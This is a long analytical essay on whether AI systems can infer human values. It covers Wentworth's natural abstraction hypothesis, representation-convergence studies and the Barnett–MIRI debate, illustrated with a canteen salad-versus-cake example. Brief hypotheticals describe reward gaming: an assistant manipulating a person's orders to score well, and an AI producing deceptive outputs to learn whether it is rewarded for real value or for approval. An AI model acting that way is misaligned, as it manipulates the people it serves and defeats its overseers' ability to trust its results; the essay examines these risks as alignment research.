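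On this account, a language model's assumptions are most useful in situations like those people have already written about. The woman in the canteen is in such a situation, because people have long written about temptation. But suppose the canteen starts serving a cake with the same nutritional value as a salad. The old judgement that she "wants the salad" could have meant that she wants to be healthy, that she likes greens, or that she wants to be someone who can resist cake. Until now, all three were reasons to choose the salad, so the people whose writing trained the model rarely had reason to say which they meant.

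## The view that human values are a pattern any good predictor will learn

Armstrong's proposal depends on what people have written. If no one had ever described eating a slice of cake as a lapse, a language model would have no such judgement to reproduce. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth made the stronger claim that a system trained to predict the world will probably form a concept of human values much as it forms a concept of trees, because both are regularities that help with prediction. On this view, text is only one source of evidence about human values, and a model could learn the right concept even where its training text describes them poorly or not at all.

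Wentworth did not think this would make AI systems safe without further effort. He put the chance that the whole path works at about 10 per cent.

### From molecules to trees

A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so it would contain all there is to know about their values. But nobody could give those values to a machine as its goal, because nothing in the simulation marks which arrangements of molecules are the values. The simulation lacks what Wentworth calls the embedding, the rule that locates the values within the model. He concludes that predictive power alone does not define human values. This agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann, who argue that an interpreter who knows a person's entire policy still cannot tell what the person wants.

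The same gap exists for trees, since a molecular simulation of a forest has no labels marking where the trees are. Yet neural networks trained without labels often learn a simple embedding of "tree", such as one neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons. This happens across different architectures and datasets, so Wentworth looks for the explanation in trees themselves. His explanation, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is roughly as follows.

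1. Most details of an object have no traceable effect far away. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree's bark disturb the surrounding air, but the random motion of the air soon drowns out the disturbance.
2. A small amount of information survives, such as the tree's species and rough size. It helps to predict distant things, including other trees.
3. A predictor with limited capacity cannot keep track of every molecule, so it does better by storing a summary of what survives.
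4. What survives depends mostly on the world, so different predictors should settle on similar summaries.

One commenter accepted most of this but thought the patterns a predictor learns also depend on what it is built to look for, such as things that recur and stay in one place. Brains and image networks both have a concept of "tree", but neither seems to have one of "head or thumb but not any other body part". People can form the second concept if someone describes it, so the commenter suggested that naturalness is a matter of degree.

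Wentworth thinks good predictors will probably learn human values as a pattern, even though evolution assembled those values from whatever happened to help people reproduce. He points out that trees are just as jumbled inside, and that "human" is still a good summary because learning about one person tells you a lot about people elsewhere. He expects the information in that summary to divide into parts, with values as one of them, roughly as a branching pattern is one part of what we know about a tree. He put the probability at about 70 per cent that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple embedding of human values. His largest source of doubt was how to treat properties of natural abstractions.

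The comparison with branching patterns is the weakest step, because we can photograph a tree's branches but can observe only the policy of the woman in the canteen, not her values. The impossibility result concerns whether that policy divides into values and errors in only one way.

### When one mind's concept must appear in another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables (quantities that nobody observes directly). W. V. O. Quine had pointed out that theories can agree on every prediction and still have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever latent variable he uses.

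They assume that each agent's latent variable explains everything the two observations have in common. In symbols, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, a condition they call mediation. Alice gets her guarantee if and only if Λ also satisfies redundancy, which means that she could work it out from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and once we know the bias, neither half helps us predict the other. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

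The guarantee holds because Bob's variable has to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. Each of them determines Λ, so they share it, and Bob's variable must therefore determine it too. The converse holds because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, and the guarantee covers both choices only if Alice can compute Λ from each. The theorem tolerates small errors, which matters because interesting cases are rarely exact.

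Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem covers only agents who already make the same predictions. Still, the theorem gives a precise sense in which the world, rather than the learner, can determine a concept.

### How a rough signal could select the concept

A model can contain a concept of human values without pursuing them. To make it pursue them, developers have to train it on data about what people want, such as ratings, and Wentworth assumes that any such data is only a proxy for human values. With enough data, a capable learner will fit the proxy itself, including the raters' mistakes.

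His hope depends on the labels being noisy enough to be consistent with people's actual values as well as with the process that produced the labels. A system built on a pretrained model can then score well by using the concept of values it already has, and may never learn to model the raters in detail.

Some invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose the pretrained model has about a million concepts that the labels could refer to, so selecting one takes about 20 bits of evidence. If each label supplies 0.1 bits, 200 labels are enough to select "what people value". A detailed model of the raters, including their moods and blind spots, takes another 40 bits because the system must build it from scratch, but it fits each label better by 0.01 bits. Between 200 and 4,000 labels, the system does best by using its concept of human values, and after that the model of the raters does better.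 Wentworth warns that in practice there may be no such range.

He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the embedding exists, which he thought 70 per cent likely. Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14 per cent, which is consistent with his overall figure. He halved that overall figure for the long term, when AI systems design their successors.

A later reviewer of the post thought that learning theory supported the central idea even without assumptions about neural networks. If values are simple to describe in terms of features the model has already learned, learning them takes fewer labels. The reviewer added that some data is still necessary, along with some model of how that data relates to values, which can be wrong in the usual ways.

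### The rival concept: what people say

A commenter on the original post raised the main objection, which is that a very good predictor will have a concept of what people say about values as well as any concept of the values themselves. It will probably have several such concepts, since different groups say different things. If the training signal consists of human statements, one of these will fit it better than a concept of the values themselves.

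In the numerical example, this eliminates the window, because "what people say they value" is already among the million concepts and the system doesn't need 40 bits to build it. If this concept also fits each label better by 0.01 bits, it is ahead by 2 bits after 200 labels, or odds of 4 to 1. After 1,000 labels, the odds are about 1,000 to 1.

Wentworth agreed, saying this was why he expected the path to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, and that his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent already took it into account. Elsewhere in the discussion he claimed that natural concepts are sparse, so few of them lie close together, but he had not yet written out the argument. He also thought that most proxies are so poor that some other natural concept matches them better than the intended one. If the proxy is what people on Twitter call ethical, for example, the closest match probably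 has something to do with signalling.

The remaining option is trial and error, in which developers try many training objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. Wentworth himself says the likely failure is that this selects for systems that look as if they work. The commenter suggested temporarily removing the concepts based on what people say, so that the signal would settle on the concept of human values. But whoever removed them would first have to tell them apart from values, which is the original difficulty.

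Wentworth's own later writing seems to strengthen the objection. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), he separates what people value, which he measures by the yearning they feel when they imagine something, from "Goodness", the messages people spread about what others should value. He considers Goodness a coherent thing, but he writes of human values that we don't really know "whether they're A Thing at all". If he is right, a predictor trained on text has a clearer pattern to find in the messages than in the values.

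The new measure is also open to dispute. On reflection, one commenter values helping sick friends, but feels annoyance rather than yearning at the thought of delivering their groceries. The woman in the canteen might feel yearning both when she imagines having cake at lunch and when she imagines being healthy at seventy.

### The things people value, and values themselves

Wentworth later said that almost everyone he had talked to about *Alignment By Default* had missed the distinction between human values and the inputs to those values. He is confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than quantum fields or random sets of atoms. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary far more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. In one discussion he said that his 70 per cent estimate had been about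 the inputs, and raised it to at least 85. But the original post applies the figure to "a simple embedding of human values", so the clarification substantially weakens the original claim.

The narrower claim is plausible, and even disagreement between cultures gives it some support. Two societies can disagree about how much liberty to give up for order only if both have a concept of liberty.

Shared concepts also make reward functions easier to state. Once a system has the concepts of salad and cake, the reward function "1 for salad, 0 for cake" takes only a few symbols to write down. Wentworth relies on this when he argues that human values don't have to be a utility function, as long as whatever people have instead can be described briefly in a system full of natural abstractions. But "0 for salad, 1 for cake" is just as short, so shared concepts don't favour either reward function.

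The commenter who proposed degrees of naturalness also distinguished two meanings of "human values". The first is whatever an ideal philosopher would arrive at after very long reflection. The commenter doubted that this is a natural abstraction, since someone could see ten examples of it without recognising what they had in common. The second is what people mean when they use the term. A model can learn this from language whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, which brings the argument back to Armstrong's view. The commenter expected the learned concept to be a contradictory mess with plenty of displays of virtue.

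### The pointers problem

Even the inputs to a person's reward function raise a difficulty, which Wentworth described in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People value things they infer from what they see and hear, such as friends, forests and the happiness of strangers, rather than the sensations themselves. The inputs are therefore latent variables in the person's own model of the world. People also care about the true state of these things, so someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to believe that the friend is happy.

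A machine that learns from human judgements can easily learn to track what people believe is happening instead of what is actually happening. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some, a genocide is taking place, but it appears in the pictures only when news reports cover it. People rank the worlds where they see mass graves low, and the AI infers that they prefer genocides to go unreported.

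To do better, the AI must find what in the world corresponds to the things in a person's head, and sometimes nothing does, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. In the canteen, suppose the woman orders salad for her health, but the dressing contains more sugar than the cake. An AI with an accurate idea of health can recognise her goal and suggest another dish. Now suppose she eats greens to flush out toxins that do not exist. If the AI adopts her beliefs about the body, it will be wrong about the body, but if it keeps its own, nothing in its model corresponds to the toxins and her reward function has no input. It could decide that she "really" wants to be healthy, but that is a judgement about what she would want if she knew better.

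The problem adds a further kind of ambiguity to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, where the difficulty comes from not knowing the planner. Wentworth assumes an ideal planner, who reasons perfectly and always maximises expected reward, and finds that much of the reward function still can't be inferred from behaviour. For example, a person may care about the happiness of people whom none of their choices will ever affect, and no choice can reveal that concern. Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023), calls a closely related difficulty the value generalization problem: people care about much more than they can show by acting, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

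The theorem about natural latents is a partial answer. A concept that meets the two conditions has a counterpart in the other agent's model, so "tree" should carry over and the toxins should not. But the theorem requires the two agents to make the same predictions about some part of the world, so its guarantee doesn't hold where a helper predicts better than the person does, which is where the helper is most useful.

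### Evidence from comparing models

If the hypothesis is true, separately trained networks should represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and that the similarity grows as the networks improve, even when one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite the work as a sign that concepts converge by default. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people, proposing that if brains share the same representation, the factors that bring models closer to it, such as scale and competence, should also bring them closer to recordings of brain activity.

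*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence already overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks converge to. Other work from 2026 gives reasons for more caution.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even when there is no real similarity to detect. Wider networks get higher scores on many measures by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers mean more chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and measured how far the real score exceeded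 the shuffled ones.

After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures of overall structure but survived in measures of local neighbourhoods, which check whether two networks pick the same items as nearest to a given item. The networks agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. If each network lists the 10 nearest of 999 other items, the lists should overlap by only about 1 per cent by chance, whatever the networks' width.

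The dispute continues. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting for the best-matching layer can itself remove a trend in overall structure, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in scale and also in what they compare, since some compare relations and others compare distances.

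For Wentworth's view, why models agree matters more than how much they agree. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data, and finds that it is concentrated in how models process inputs and does not extend to how they reason. The score is one of the global measures that Gröger and colleagues criticised, so part of the gap may come from the measure.

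*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct test of whether models learn from the world or from the way people write. Concepts that people associate with each other reliably clustered together in three of the four models it examined, but true synonyms in different wording did so in only one. This is what one would expect if the models mostly tracked which words occur together, though four models are too few to settle the matter, and the paper leaves the question open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, because models that agree may simply share a statistical structure.

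Even if models converged completely on how they represent objects, they would not necessarily converge on values. For any reward function R and its negative, −R, the difference in value between two outcomes has the same size, so outcomes that are close in value under R are equally close under −R. Two models could therefore match on every neighbour and every distance while one had the salad lover's reward function and the other had the cake lover's. Measures of similarity between representations cannot detect this kind of difference. Model families that seem to share most of their concepts also still differ measurably in the values they express.

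### Whether a natural pattern avoids the impossibility result

Naturalness gives a reason to reject the degenerate decompositions that Occam's razor did not exclude. These decompositions, such as the planner that produces salad and then cake whatever the desire, contain the whole policy without summarising it, so they don't help a predictor with limited capacity. The explanation that she means to eat well but weakens in front of food is much more useful, because it also helps predict how she will behave at a buffet and how other people behave in canteens.

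The theorem does not determine which of the explanations a friend might give is correct. It defines a natural latent as a function of the observations, so a natural latent can take different values only where the observations differ. Let X₁ be the woman's lunches in January and X₂ her lunches in March. Her habit of ordering salad and taking cake can be inferred from either month, and given the habit, neither month provides any more information about the other, so the habit is a natural latent. "She wants the salad" is not, because someone who wanted the cake and ordered salad for appearances would have had the same lunches in both months.

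A defender can add her conversation, her brain activity and the behaviour of millions of other people to the observations. This would probably reveal more structure, perhaps one process that makes plans and another that responds to the smell of icing. A good predictor would represent both, but it would also represent anchoring and procrastination, since common errors are as regular as common desires and just as useful for prediction. Somebody still has to say whether the planning process expresses her values and the response to icing interferes with it, or the reverse. Philosophers who regard beliefs and desires as real patterns in behaviour face a similar question about which patterns count.

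So the view needs a normative assumption, that a certain natural pattern is the right one to serve. This assumption has an advantage over Armstrong's, because it does not require the interpretations in human writing to be roughly correct. But it has less content than his, which can draw on people's written opinions about which acts are lapses. Wentworth accepts that some such assumption is necessary. Replying to a critic of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, he wrote that at some point one has to work out "what counts as evidence about value", and that he would be very wary of letting society's messages decide it. His answer is the feeling of yearning, which he chose by reflecting on his own case.

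## Whether a model that can state human values provides a usable value function

A model can contain information about what people value without giving an interpreter any way to extract it. Wentworth's simulation of every molecule in a group of people has this problem. In a 2023 post, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 did not have it, because anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

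Barnett was writing about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers had argued for years that it would be very hard to make a powerful AI pursue human values. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, as did his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Much of the exchange was about who had predicted what. But the participants also disagreed about whether having a source of sensible judgments is the same as having a usable value function, which matters for reward inference.

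### What Barnett claimed

Barnett discussed the value identification problem, the problem of specifying a function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from others. He set the standard at ordinary human judgement and distinguished this problem from getting a system to understand human values. A system might understand them perfectly and still be useless as a source of them, because it might lie or stay silent, whereas a value function has to judge any outcome it is given. According to Barnett, GPT-4 nearly did this, with "fidelity approaching an average human", though only for outcomes described in text. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model that also handled images whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

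He argued that MIRI had presented two hard problems, specifying the function and getting a machine to pursue it, and that specifying the function now looked easier than MIRI had suggested. He warned at the top of the post that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought AIs would fail to understand human values. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

Barnett's evidence came from MIRI's older writing. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone wants to save their mother from a burning building but wishes only for her to be further from its centre, and a device can grant that wish without saving her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs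 to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, because GPT-4 already acted on what its users meant.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because developers have to put something that complicated into an AI's goals, and they have no reliable way to put anything there. Getting it into the AI's predictions is a different and much easier task. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but they are not what prevents anyone from building one. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* making the same distinction.

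Barnett protested that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. He then accepted a commenter's summary of the dispute as reasonably accurate. According to this summary, MIRI argued that human values are a small target, so an AI will not come to care about them by chance. Barnett answered that a very short piece of code can now point at roughly the right target by calling GPT and asking it what's good.

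Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves any part of the alignment problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone lacks context and thinks too slowly to advise on every decision, while developers can build a language model into the system itself. Another participant asked what a machine with human-level moral judgement would add, since humans already have it, and suggested that it might provide enormous numbers of new judgements without hiring thousands of people. That would help reward inference considerably, because an interpreter needs judgements about many goals and many kinds of lapse in many settings, more than any panel could supply.

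Soares questioned whether the verdicts themselves were enough. If asked what to do when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, GPT-4 would know to call an ambulance, but Soares said this had never been the hard part of specifying values. He said the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does not achieve this. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could also single out such concepts nearly as well as ordinary people. Soares didn't dispute the comparison, but he thought ordinary people couldn't do it either, at least not directly and not in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimiser.

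He did think that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing a system at a process of human reflection instead of writing down what the process would conclude. But he warned against pointing it at a language model's picture of human reflection, because subtle flaws in the model's picture of how people do philosophy could compound into large differences in the outcome. Pressed for a prediction, he doubted that a model trained only on data up to 1990 would suggest such indirect approaches if asked what superintelligent machines should do, though he admitted that this was only a tangential test.

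### Consulting a function and maximising it

Suppose a value function gives the right score to 99.9 per cent of outcomes. Someone who consults it about everyday choices will seldom meet a mistake. But if a system searches a million outcomes for the highest score, about a thousand of the scores will be wrong. If even one of those errors puts a bad outcome above every good one, the search will return a bad outcome. This is why Soares insists on "robustly", and why a function that works well for everyday advice may fail when a system maximises it.

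A commenter in a related discussion made the same distinction while criticising Soares's analogy about pictures of faces. Modern image generators produce convincing faces by drawing from the range of typical ones, whereas some earlier systems roughly searched for the image that scored highest as a face. The commenter argued that modelling typical cases is far easier than building a score that stays reliable under such a search. This helps explain why GPT-4's answers are so good, but it also makes their quality weak evidence of what would happen if a system searched for the outcomes that GPT-4 rates highest.

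Barnett accepted part of this. He wrote that a human-level specification of values might produce "weird bugs" if a superintelligence optimised it to the extreme, so developers would still need better ways of overseeing such systems. But he thought MIRI had raised the standard, and he questioned why it had used examples about a broom and a mother in a fire if the difficulty was always about superhuman moral judgement. Another commenter had a similar suspicion. Barnett also pointed out that Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence than build such an AI from scratch, although enhanced humans would not necessarily have superhuman moral judgement. These are fair criticisms of the examples, but an interpreter can't use them to determine how accurate a value function has to be, because that depends on its intended use.

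*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* raises the opposing question of why, if a reward model is slightly wrong in some places, we wouldn't just lose some value in those places. The loss does seem limited in this way if nothing seeks those places out. An assistant that only chooses between today's salad and today's cake has little room to exploit an error. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger similarly argued, in the discussion of Barnett's post, that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot and unsafe as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit any difference between its values and ours.

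### Two meanings of "human values"

After reading the thread, one commenter concluded that the two sides were defining human values differently. For Barnett and most of the commenters, human values are what people say they value and say they would do in various situations. For MIRI, they are what people would endorse after idealised reflection. Yudkowsky's version of this is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The commenter was not sure that MIRI's definition is coherent.

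On the first definition, GPT-4 can supply human values, and so can a random passer-by. On MIRI's definition, the interpreter needs something that can deliberate, form new concepts and notice new considerations. The commenter thought this was about as hard as original scientific work and well beyond GPT-4, a 2023 model. The commenter quoted Yudkowsky from 2008 as evidence that he had long meant the reflective kind of value. Yudkowsky wrote then that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases of "good" and would need full moral arguments to settle them, so human-labelled examples cannot convey the concept to an AI.

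Barnett replied that reflective values are the target for a superintelligence acting entirely on its own. MIRI had advised first building something more limited, such as a system that cures cancer without killing patients, and had described communicating even that goal as difficult. Barnett considered GPT-4 substantial progress on this limited problem. His answer seems reasonable for tasks where the person giving the instruction knows what they want.

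If we ask the woman in the canteen what she values, she may well say the salad, but if we ask what she would do at the counter, an honest answer is that she would take the cake. Both answers count as her values on the first definition, so that definition contains the conflict that reward inference has to resolve. The reflective definition would resolve it, but perhaps unexpectedly. After thinking for a long time about health, pleasure and her colleagues' opinions, she might decide that she had been worrying about lunch for no good reason. A model could predict both of her present answers perfectly and still fail to predict that conclusion.

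### What reward inference needs from the model

The dispute runs together four claims:

1. The model has information about what people value.
2. It reports this information when someone asks.
3. Its reports are correct.
4. Some system acts on them.

Both sides agree that models have information about human values. Barnett's distinctive claim was that GPT-4 also reports it. Soares doubted that the reports are correct in the cases where an optimiser would put most weight on them, and Yudkowsky was mostly talking about whether a model would act on those values. An interpreter who wants to know what the woman values needs information, a way to obtain it and a reason to believe it. Whether a machine would then pursue her values is a separate problem. Soares's objection therefore applies directly to using models in reward inference, whereas Yudkowsky could be entirely right about motivation without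 weakening the case for using them.

The separation is not complete, because how a system was trained to act affects what it reports. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in a comment that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so it tends to give answers that people like those who gave the feedback would rate highly. Those answers will be correct when these people know the right answer, but may not be otherwise. An interpreter therefore needs some reason to trust the reports, though this is a much weaker requirement than being sure what the model would do with power.

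Later restatements have mostly concerned action. A year after his post, Barnett regretted its careless wording and put the emphasis on conduct, arguing that language models generally do what users intend instead of following instructions with disastrous literalness. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the MIRI side's case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of the book's online supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, considers whether training on human text leads AIs to care about the things people care about, and answers "Yes, but this doesn't help much." It argues that such training makes human concepts more salient to an AI, but that a more advanced AI's drives would come from a complicated balance of internal forces, and that caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. The supplement compares this to asking monkeys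 at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, which improves the odds astronomically but leaves them hopeless. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists a critique of the book that Barnett wrote with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

*Alignment is proven tractable* divides alignment into choosing values, loading them into a model, preventing anything from erasing them, and making sure they apply acceptably across a very wide range of situations. It claims the most progress on loading, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 as a challenge worthy of some of the next generation's best mathematicians. But it also says that the values in current models do not yet generalise nearly as far as one would like, which matters even to someone who only wants to ask the model questions.

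### Why correct verdicts do not make a reward prior

A reward prior has to assign probabilities to whole reward functions, and many of these can agree with every correct verdict the model has given on individual outcomes.

There are two possible reward functions for the woman's noon meal. R_order gives 1 if she is eating what she ordered the evening before, and 0 otherwise. R_health gives 1 if the meal is healthy, and 0 otherwise. Until now she has always ordered salad.

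| What she ordered | What she eats | R_order | R_health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 1 | 1 |
| Salad | Cake | 0 | 0 |
| Cake | Cake | 1 | 0 |
| Cake | Salad | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows cover every familiar lunch. A model that rates the salad as good and the cake as bad is correct in both rows under either reward function, so its accuracy there is no reason to prefer one function to the other. When a colleague retires and the woman orders cake for the first time, a helper with R_order brings her the cake, but a helper with R_health brings her a salad.

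Barnett could reply that the interpreter should ask the model about the retirement party. This is good advice, and a model that can answer is more useful than a fixed rule. But the model's success on familiar lunches doesn't show that its new answer is correct. A commenter in a related discussion pointed out that training data do not uniquely determine how to generalise beyond them, so the rest has to come from the model and the training procedure. A language model has probably absorbed people's many opinions about retirement parties, but the further a case lies from anything people have discussed, the more the answer depends on how the model happens to generalise. If ten such cases are open and each could score 0 or 1, 1,024 reward functions fit all the verdicts known to be correct.

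An assistant that maximises its reward can also create unfamiliar cases. If it maximises R_order and also writes the evening menu, it can score 1 every day by talking her into ordering whatever the kitchen staff want to get rid of. Soares recalled Yudkowsky describing a more deliberate version, in which an AI wonders whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up. It could find out by making something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing how they rate it.

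The short instruction to call GPT and ask what's good does not distinguish between the candidates either. One commenter pointed out that as a model of the world improves, everything in it becomes easier to specify, including the wrong things. "What is good for her", "what she would say is good for her" and "what would please whoever is asking" all get short descriptions. The commenter was discussing which goals an AI would acquire in training, but the point also applies to a simplicity prior on reward functions, which depends only on differences in description length.

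### Weighing planners, and being calibrated

An interpreter with a correct distribution over what people want would still need a prior over planners. If each planner determines the policy completely, the interpreter multiplies the probability of each goal by the share of people with that goal who would behave as the observed person does, then compares the products.

Suppose a model correctly states that 70 per cent of people in her position want the salad and 30 per cent want the cake. Suppose also that 10 per cent of those who want salad give in at the counter every day, and 40 per cent of those who want cake order salad every evening for appearances. Multiplying each share by its rate gives 0.07 for salad and 0.12 for cake, so the probability that she wants the cake is about 63 per cent. If we swap the two rates, the products become 0.28 and 0.03, and the probability that she wants the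 salad is about 90 per cent. The conclusion reverses even though the model's statement about what people want is the same in both cases.

An interpreter can also ask the model for these rates, as in the inverted procedure that Mindermann seems to have proposed. But the rates describe how people go wrong, and a model's good record of judging which outcomes are good is little evidence that it estimates them accurately. Barnett's "human value function" also concerns what is good by ordinary standards, and the woman whose reward is being inferred may want something unusual.

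The probabilities also need to be calibrated, so that answers given with 80 per cent probability are right about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a helper can leave the woman's two choices alone, which scores 0 whichever food she wants, or make sure that she has salad both times. Intervening scores 2 if she wants the salad and −6 if she wants the cake, because the helper has then also overruled her. If q is the probability that she wants the salad, the expected score from intervening is 2q − 6(1 − q), or 8q − 6, so the helper should intervene only if q is above 0.75. If the model reports 0.95, the helper will expect a score of 1.6. But if answers like that are right only 70 per cent of the time, the true average is −0.4, and the helper should have left her alone. Watching more lunches would not expose the error, since both explanations predict them equally well.

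Researchers can measure how well calibrated a model is about what people report by asking those people. They have no way to check what people would endorse after ideal reflection, so if a model assigns 95 per cent probability to a claim about that, it has no track record to support the figure.

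## The view that the choice has only been moved into the training data

When a model gives 80 per cent to "she wants the salad", the figure comes from what people have written, since the woman's own behaviour fits the rival explanation equally well. A sceptic will object that writing is also behaviour, and that the writers' reasons are just as open to dispute as hers. On this view, relying on a language model moves the gap that Armstrong and Mindermann found between behaviour and values into the training data, where fewer people will notice it, without narrowing it.

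### The argument in steps

1. Writing is behaviour. A writer in a given situation picks words.
2. A model trained to predict text learns the policy of writers, meaning which words they produce in which contexts.
3. Theorem 1 holds for every policy, so it holds for this one. The same corpus could come from writers who report people's goals truthfully or from writers who say whatever makes them look good.
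4. Anyone who reads "she gave in and had the cake" as a true report therefore makes a normative assumption that the corpus cannot supply.
5. Anyone who prompts the model makes another, by choosing which writers it imitates.
6. So the choice that behaviour left open is still open. It has only moved into the corpus and the prompt.

The second step is a fair description of pretraining. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) says that pretraining optimises a base model only to generate plausible-looking text. Plausible text about the woman in the canteen is whatever people would probably write about her, whether or not it is true.

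The third step relies on Theorem 1, which concerns an agent with one fixed response to each situation. Writers are less regular than that, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting also covers agents who seem to act at random, and agents whose acts depend on everything that came before, since the whole history can count as part of the current situation. A writer halfway through a sentence is an agent of this kind. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried reward inference on language models themselves, applying inverse reinforcement learning to models that developers had trained to avoid toxic language. The reward models they recovered predicted human preferences with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but, as usual, it was ambiguous which reward function was the right one.

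The prompt can change how a model describes the woman's choice. A model continuing a slimming club's newsletter will probably write that she gave in, while one continuing a restaurant review may write that she came to her senses.

### Who has argued this

The works closest to the full argument each state only part of it, so it is best read as a consequence of the impossibility result. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, a short post, draws several corollaries from that result, including that unsupervised learning, which uses data without labelled answers, cannot deduce human preferences. Another is that nobody can deduce how people read each other's minds merely by observing people. Pretraining is mostly unsupervised, so the post implies that a model needs some further assumption before its predictions can be used to infer what people want.

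*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assuming values take a certain form, such as a utility function, and using data only to estimate its parameters "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". The paper discusses assumed frameworks, not pretraining corpora, but the reasoning applies to both. Someone who assumes that writers report their goals truthfully, and then lets a model estimate those goals, has also settled the main question before looking at any data.

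In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues apply Hume's point to training data. They criticise Delphi, a 2021 system that gives moral verdicts on briefly described situations. Its developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, a record of what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that such a model can at best mimic the views of the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. But when it gives a user the verdict that something is wrong, it is prescribing, and nobody has argued for the step from recording people's views to prescribing.

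Reward inference seems to require less than Delphi did, because the interpreter has to work out what the woman wants but not whether anyone should give it to her. Armstrong and Mindermann think Hume's gap still arises, though it might not if her wants are plain facts. In their view, to say that she wants the salad is to count her noon choice as a mistake, which applies a standard that her choices don't contain. A writer who says "She gave in" is also applying a standard. A model that predicts this sentence well has learned a fact about writers, and the interpreter still has to decide whether to adopt their standard.

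LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, is sceptical on broader grounds. He argues that behaviour is only ever a proxy for values, that pretraining is inadequate because values shift over time, and that language models' output is literally meaningless because its meaning comes from the people who read it. Even if the last claim were true, it would not rule out using models in reward inference. A thermometer reading has no meaning of its own either, but it is useful because it varies with the temperature. The interpreter needs to know whether a model's words vary with people's goals or only with what people write about goals.

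### Why observation leaves the odds where they were

Suppose the prior from the corpus is wrong. One might hope that watching the woman for long enough would correct it. By Bayes' rule,

odds after observing = odds before × P(behaviour | salad story) / P(behaviour | cake story).

Both stories predict with certainty that she will choose salad in the evening and cake at noon, so the fraction is 1 every day. Prior odds of 4 to 1 for the salad story therefore stay at 4 to 1, even after twenty years of lunches. On the scoring used earlier, a helper with those odds arranges two salads and expects to average 1.2. If only one in five women like her actually wants the salad, the average is −1.2, and the helper can never discover the error from her lunches.

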